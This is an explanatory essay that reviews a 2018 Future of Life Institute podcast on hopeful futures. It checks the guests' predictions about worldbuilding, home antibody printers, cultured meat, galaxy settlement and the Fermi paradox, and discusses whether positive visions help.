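It is much weaker for prediction. If a world depends on five independent guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. Adding detail makes a future easier to imagine but less likely to happen. Dempsey accepted that everything depends on the quality of the inputs.

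Her best evidence that worldbuilding leads to action was a project with several dozen members of a Native Alaskan tribe. She said the project led to a partnership with MIT that brought a digital fabrication laboratory to their reservation. That is a real result, although the tribe might have found such a partner through ordinary planning.

The summit took place in Scotts Valley, California, from 28 to 31 March 2019. FLI ran it with 7th Future, the Partnership on AI and the Foresight Institute, where Duettmann worked, according to Foresight's *Augmented Intelligence Summit*. The organisers wanted to test whether a group could inclusively develop a concrete, realistic vision of a good future with AI, in enough detail to inform policy. FLI's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* includes the programme.

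Participants worked on "Planet 7", an imagined Earth in 2045 meant to be both plausible and desirable. They first invented a character and described a day in that person's life. Then small groups designed the planet's systems, such as its healthcare and democratic processes, and combined them into a single timeline. Duettmann ran a war game in which red teams attacked Planet 7 and blue teams defended it. In a later exercise, groups pursued goals on the planet and reported whether they had succeeded, like players of *Dungeons & Dragons*.

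The war game was a sensible addition, because people who have just designed a utopia are unlikely to look for its weaknesses unprompted. But the speakers came mostly from universities, technology companies and nonprofits, a narrow group to design a future for everybody.

The summit seems to have produced little beyond the experience itself. In the December 2019 episode, Tucker Davey of FLI praised it for bringing together people from different disciplines, but named no resulting policy or project. Kumar (2020), in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, listed eight highlights of FLI's year, including a short fiction contest but not the summit. Aguirre did credit the Puerto Rico conference with a long list of project ideas, some of which were "gathering dust" because there were too few people to carry them out.

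FLI kept the method, though. In 2022 it ran a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to describe a good world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, with a timeline and stories about a day in the life of its people. The summit had used the same date and both exercises. FLI then interviewed the creators of eight entries for a podcast series, *Imagine a World*. One episode, *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*, is about "Core Central", in which seven academics imagined one advanced AI system for the whole planet. Because the contest was open to the public, it came closer to the inclusiveness that the summit had promised.

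In 2018 Duettmann's website, existentialhope.com, was a reading list with a set of Google documents on which anyone could comment, and its only meetups were in San Francisco. She said it was in its infancy and relied on volunteers. It has since grown into a programme of the Foresight Institute, with its own podcast. Beatrice Erkers, who leads the programme, appears with Duettmann in the institute's *A Vision of Existential Hope for the New Year*.

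### Protection by the next morning

Sandberg made the most specific prediction in the episode. He thought that within one or two decades, between 2028 and 2038, a "little home vaccine machine" might make everybody resistant to a dangerous new pathogen by the morning after it appeared.

Sandberg confused vaccines with antibodies. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece or version of the pathogen, and the body usually takes a couple of weeks to make its own antibodies. The protection can last for years. Injected antibodies work within hours but fade over weeks or months. Only injected antibodies could protect anyone by the next morning, so the machine Sandberg described would be an antibody printer, and people would have to keep using it or get a vaccine later.

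He also described how such a machine would work. Scientists would sequence the pathogen in a few hours, and software would find good proteins to target. Machines would then generate antibodies automatically and test them for harm. He thought this could produce a vaccine within weeks or days, instead of the months that flu vaccines take.

COVID-19 tested this idea just over a year later. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. But Britain did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until 2 December, after a trial with more than 40,000 people. Antibody treatments were not much faster. Eli Lilly first gave one to patients in June, and American regulators authorised it in November.

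Sandberg was therefore right that design could take days, but design accounted for very little of the delay. Testing whether the products worked and were safe, and making enough of them, took most of the year. A home printer might solve the manufacturing problem, but people would still need to test whether a new antibody was safe to inject.

AI has since made the design step even easier. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that general-purpose language models can help design new proteins that bind to chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News. That rate is useful for a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates, but a household would need a protein that works the first time. A protein can also bind to a virus without stopping it.

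A machine that can print any protein could also print poisonous ones such as ricin, a danger Sandberg did not mention. Every home machine would need strict limits on what it makes, and those limits would have to withstand hacking. Sandberg's prediction has up to 12 years left, but rapid production at regional factories looks much more likely than a machine in every kitchen.

Another obstacle he described has shrunk faster. Sandberg said that proving software correct had been so expensive that hardly anyone outside the military bothered. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

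### Meat without animals

Aguirre thought eating meat was destructive by almost any measure, but he expected persuasion alone to end it very slowly. He thought people would stop eating animals if technology made meat grown from animal cells, or a good vegetarian substitute, cheaper than meat from animals, just as tasty and a little healthier. He gave no date for this, but he was sure that people in 100 or 200 years would look back on meat-eating as crazy.

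Regulators in several countries have approved cultured meat. Singapore approved the first product in December 2020, and two American companies received permission to sell cultured chicken in June 2023. Israel and Australia have also approved products.

Price is still the main problem. Aguirre's condition was that cultured meat should be cheaper than meat, and it is still far from meeting it. In May 2024 the company Good Meat began selling shredded chicken at a butcher's shop in Singapore for 7.20 Singapore dollars per 120 grams (about 60 Singapore dollars a kilogram). That was several times the price of ordinary chicken, even though only 3% of the product was cultured chicken, the expensive ingredient, and most of the rest was plant protein.

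He had also hoped that a good enough product would avoid "a huge cultural fight", but cultured meat became the subject of one. Italy banned it in 2023, before anyone was selling it there. Florida and Alabama followed in 2024, and by the end of 2025 five more American states had passed permanent or temporary bans. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented his state's ban as resistance to a global elite that wanted to force people to eat meat from a petri dish. Where such laws remain in force, shops would be unable to sell cultured meat even if it became cheap and delicious.

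## What long-term futures did they describe, and does describing them help?

Some of the guests' hopes are so distant that nothing since 2018 could be evidence for or against them. Sandberg was writing a book called *Grand Futures*, about how big the future could be if humanity survives. He thought people could live on Earth as a normal biological species for hundreds of millions of years. If they stopped being biological, they might last until protons decay, more than 10³⁰ years from now. Clark had read that physicists had sketched how to grow a new universe in a laboratory, so humanity might survive even the end of this one.

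### Settling other galaxies

Sandberg told Conn that a civilisation could settle a very large part of the universe with about a Mercury-sized planet's worth of matter in each galaxy. He and Stuart Armstrong had worked this out in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They asked what known physics allows, including machines that nobody can build yet. Their two large assumptions are that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Nature already has self-copying machines, such as the acorn, which weighs a gram and uses sunlight to grow into a tree that produces more acorns.

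The plan begins on Mercury, where robots with one square kilometre of solar panels start mining. They throw the material into orbit around the sun and turn it into mirrors, which speed up the mining by beaming power back to the mine. The robots dismantle Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The mirrors then power electromagnetic guns that fire probes at every galaxy within reach. (The expansion of the universe has already put many others out of reach.) Each probe carries a rocket for slowing down and a 30-gram replicator, which builds copies of itself on arrival and sends them to the nearby stars.

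| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to gather the launch energy | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last column matters because nobody knows how to make a 30-gram replicator. A much more conservative design from 1980 weighs 500 tonnes, and using it would delay the launch by at most 11,400 years, which is negligible on a cosmic scale. The argument therefore holds even if the weight estimate is hugely wrong, but it fails if self-copying machines don't work at all. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their fission rocket is the least conservative part of the design. They also accept that dust inside the Milky Way might rule out launching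 straight from our sun, in which case the probes would need staging posts outside the galaxy.

### The empty sky

If humans could do this, other civilisations could too. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies, yet none seems to have come. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this apparent absence and the expectation that such a large universe should contain plenty of intelligent life. Sandberg said cheerfully that he and Armstrong had made the paradox "between a million and a billion times worse".

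Conn asked whether the silence should worry us. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gave the classic reason for worry. He argued that the silence implies a great filter, a very improbable step somewhere on the way to a civilisation that spreads through space. Humanity has already passed that step if it is the origin of life, but still faces it if it is surviving the invention of dangerous technology. Hanson therefore thought evidence of aliens would probably be bad news, because the easier it is for life to get as far as we have, the worse our chances of getting further. Sandberg agreed that finding ruins would be bad news, but thought finding a living civilisation would be hopeful in one respect, because it would suggest that intelligence can last.

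Six months before the episode, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that there is no paradox to explain. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long civilisations last. Most people put in a single best guess for each factor, and Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show the problem with this.

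Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, and all anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The usual method is to use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, which gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

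If we pick each of the nine factors at random from its range, multiply them together, and repeat this many times, the average is still 100 civilisations. A minority of draws in which most factors are high pull that average up, and the median draw gives only about nine. In other draws, several factors are low at once and the galaxy is probably empty. Sandberg and colleagues found that the galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time, so an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

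The real uncertainty is far wider, because nobody knows how life began. They gave the rate at which life arises a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Their resulting estimates average 27 million civilisations in our galaxy, but give a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they accounted for the fact that we have detected no other civilisations, these chances rose to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on the kind of evidence they used.

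The same calculation suggests that the filter is behind us. Evidence changes an uncertain estimate more than a firm one, and the origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor. Taking the silence into account cuts the median estimate for the share of planets that develop life by a factor of at least 7 and perhaps 10³⁷, but cuts the estimate for how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. By contrast, *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumes that every habitable Earth-like planet develops intelligent life, and explains the silence mainly by how long civilisations last.

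All this assumes that the factors are independent, which Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel questioned in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015). They used three probabilities: that life begins on a planet, that it reaches the human level, and that it then spreads through space. In one extreme case, where all three are equal, an empty sky would be bad news for us, because anything that lowers one probability lowers the others. Sandberg and colleagues checked two possible links between the factors, gamma-ray bursts and life travelling between planets, and found that they made only a modest difference. Their assumption of independence seems reasonable, since it is hard to see how the chemistry of the first cells would affect whether a civilisation destroys itself.

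They are more vulnerable on the origin of life. By their own account, their conclusion about the filter could change if the uncertainty about the steps behind us covered less than seven orders of magnitude. Some scientists think life starts easily, because it appeared so early in Earth's history. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used that early appearance to calculate, with 95% confidence, that an Earth-like planet has more than a 13% chance of producing life. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that Lineweaver and Davis began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which almost excludes tiny values before any evidence comes in. Finding life on Mars that had begun independently would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily, and would count against Sandberg's hopeful conclusion.

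Even if Sandberg is right, he has removed only one reason for pessimism. An early filter would not prevent a nuclear war, and he said we might still go extinct through our own stupidity.

### Better values or open ones?

Aguirre was "much less excited" by gadgets, wealth and a higher GDP, which he valued only as a means to happiness, fulfilment and enlightenment. He pointed out that people had long accepted slavery, the subjugation of women and mass poverty as normal. He hoped that in a hundred years people would know how to balance individual freedom against what everybody wants collectively, and would look back on us as "screwed up".

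He thought technology could make such progress easier, as household appliances had helped feminism and industry had helped to end serfdom and slavery. He advised starting from a social problem, such as a polarised public that cannot agree on what is true, and asking which invention would make it easier to solve. This is sensible, but his history gives industry too much credit. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made cotton so profitable that slavery expanded across the American South. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

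It is also hard to tell progress from mere change by how our descendants would judge us, because they would find us screwed up whether their values were better than ours or only different.

Duettmann drew a more cautious lesson from the same history. People have changed their minds about so much in a century that she expected them to do so again, and she did not want anyone to lock in today's values. She considered an alternative from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would act on what people would want if they had more time to think and were more like the people they wish they were. She thought this might work for a few basic human values, such as caring about family, because all humans share an evolutionary past. Artificial minds would not share that past, so what they would want under the same conditions could be completely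 different.

This objection applies only if artificial minds will have interests that count. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that carries out humanity's wishes. Someone who thinks machines should do nothing else has no need to consult the machines. But Duettmann expects to share the future with many kinds of mind, and she wants a voluntary world because nobody knows what is good for all of them.

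She was already writing a book about it, which became *Gaming the Future*, by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson. Its main argument, as set out in Duettmann's updated version (2024), is that people usually agree only to things they expect to benefit from, so voluntary dealings tend to move the world in "Pareto-preferred" directions, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. The book offers this as a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions. For example, a factory and its customers may both benefit from a deal that poisons the river for everyone downstream.

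A worse problem is that the strong may not need anyone's consent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that "locust-like" values, meaning growth and power for their own sake, might outcompete values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering. Duettmann and her co-authors want secure computers and decentralised defence, with many parties watching one another so that none can take over. That might work among rough equals, but it would be much less useful against an AI far ahead of everybody else.

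### One vision or many?

Conn told her listeners that the guests consistently wanted to work out what kind of future we want and aim for it. Her summary leaves out the disagreement between Tegmark, who wanted one hopeful future to "rally around", and Duettmann, who wanted people to have many positive visions.

Shared rules for cooperation could satisfy both Tegmark and Duettmann, at least for a while. Tegmark wanted peace, collaboration and growing wealth for everybody on this planet. A monk and a stockbroker could both accept that, and it is very close to Duettmann's idea of gains without losers. Tegmark could rally people around the rules and leave them to pursue whatever they like.

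The trouble starts when people want incompatible things. Tegmark saw "wasted opportunities" in the lifeless cosmos, but someone else might want to leave it alone. The rules would have to settle who may claim each galaxy, perhaps quite early. According to an interview published by 80,000 Hours, our descendants will one day be too dispersed to coordinate, so we might want to decide beforehand what should be true for all of them.

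The research group Forethought has made arguments that support each side. Its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value available, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes. If so, letting everybody go their own way could waste most of that value. But Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* lists "moral trade" among the benefits of disagreement. For example, someone who cares most about wilderness and someone who cares most about new lives could divide the galaxies, and each might get most of what they wanted.

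Any such rules must also first settle who takes part. Tegmark gave the American states as an example of people working together because of a positive vision. Under the constitution of 1789 they did cooperate while disagreeing about slavery, but the enslaved people had no say, and the arrangement collapsed into civil war in 1861. Leaving slavery unresolved was itself a terrible moral choice. Duettmann's framework includes AIs as participants, while FLI now wants superintelligence banned, at least for the time being, so they would disagree about who may join.

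### Does a positive vision make a good future more likely?

Tegmark thought that the clearer and more positive our vision of the future was, the more likely we were to achieve it. He said that students who come to his office at MIT for career advice begin by telling him what they hope to do, not that they might be murdered or get cancer. Only after hearing their hopes can he discuss the pitfalls and a strategy with them. He complained that humanity does the opposite and focuses on disasters, in films such as *Terminator*.

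But the students can leave out dangers like cancer because doctors, health insurers and MIT's campus police deal with them. Nobody does this for humanity as a whole unless some people spend their time on what could go wrong, as FLI does. Planning for humanity also involves billions of people who want different things, not just one student's career.

Even for careers, the evidence complicates Tegmark's view. In a study published in 2002, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed 83 students who were leaving a German university to look for work. Those who expected to find a good job did better over the next two years, but those who had more positive daydreams about it sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. Expecting success evidently differs from daydreaming about it, though the study could not show that the daydreams caused the poor results.

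Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen tested the cause in four experiments, reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (2011). In one, they asked some students to imagine the coming week going wonderfully and others to think about it neutrally. The first group felt less energetic and got less done that week, probably because imagining success lets people enjoy it in advance, so they feel less need to work for it.

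Sandberg noticed a similar distinction in his blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. He cited research in which hope, but not optimism, predicted how well law students did. Hopeful people in this sense believe they can reach a goal and can think of ways to get there. Tegmark asked for a strategy as well as a vision, so these findings count against only the simplest version of his claim.

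### Did visions make Silicon Valley, Germany and Italy?

Tegmark also gave a historical example. He said Silicon Valley is in California because Kennedy's vision of going to space led to massive investment in science, which gave America the best universities and eventually its technology companies. But the area's technology industry was already growing before Kennedy proposed the moon landing to Congress in May 1961. Hewlett-Packard started in Palo Alto in 1939, and Stanford opened its industrial park in 1951. In 1956 Lockheed moved its missile division to the area, and William Shockley, who had helped to invent the transistor, opened a laboratory in Mountain View. Eight of his staff left the next year to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel.

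Fairchild's early business was largely military. Its first order came from IBM, which needed 100 transistors for a bomber's computer, and Fairchild soon supplied parts for the Minuteman nuclear missile. The surge in federal money for science also began before Kennedy, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened Congress into spending more.

Apollo did accelerate the chip industry, though that industry already existed. The Apollo guidance computer took about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963, which gave chip firms a reason to make them reliable. But Kennedy's programme was not purely a positive vision. He privately told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Russians, which is the zero-sum thinking that Tegmark hoped the world would outgrow.

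Germany and Italy are no better as examples. An elected assembly in Frankfurt had a vision of a united Germany, wrote a constitution for it and in 1849 offered the crown to the king of Prussia, who refused. Unification came in 1871, after Prussia had won three wars. Italian unification also took wars, along with considerable French help. Shared ideals alone did not unite either country, though they may have made both easier to hold together afterwards.

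All of Tegmark's examples are successes. Mao's Great Leap Forward also had an inspiring vision, that China would overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years, but tens of millions of people starved. Gloomy visions sometimes do good. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed the INF treaty, although nobody can say how much the film influenced him.

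### Imagining a better society

Psychologists have also studied visions of whole societies, which are closer to what the guests had in mind. Julian Fernando and colleagues published three studies in *Functions of Utopia* (2018). In one experiment, participants who were prompted to think about their ideal society expressed stronger intentions to criticise and change their own. A further study suggested that this works better when people imagine the utopia first and then compare the present with it. This is good evidence that utopias need not make people passive.

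However, Fernando and colleagues measured individuals' intentions shortly afterwards, and people often don't act on their good intentions. Even if everybody in a country became more active, the country might not improve, since they might support opposite sides.

In *Collective Futures* (2013), Paul Bain and colleagues examined what such a vision should contain. Across eight studies, 595 people imagined society in 2050 after a particular change, such as success against climate change or the legalisation of marijuana, and rated how it would differ from today's in crime, technology, values and people's character. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently associated with support for the change. Supporters may imagine kinder results from changes they already favour. But if the vision influences support, Aguirre's compassionate society should attract more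 of it than Sandberg's four billion galaxies.
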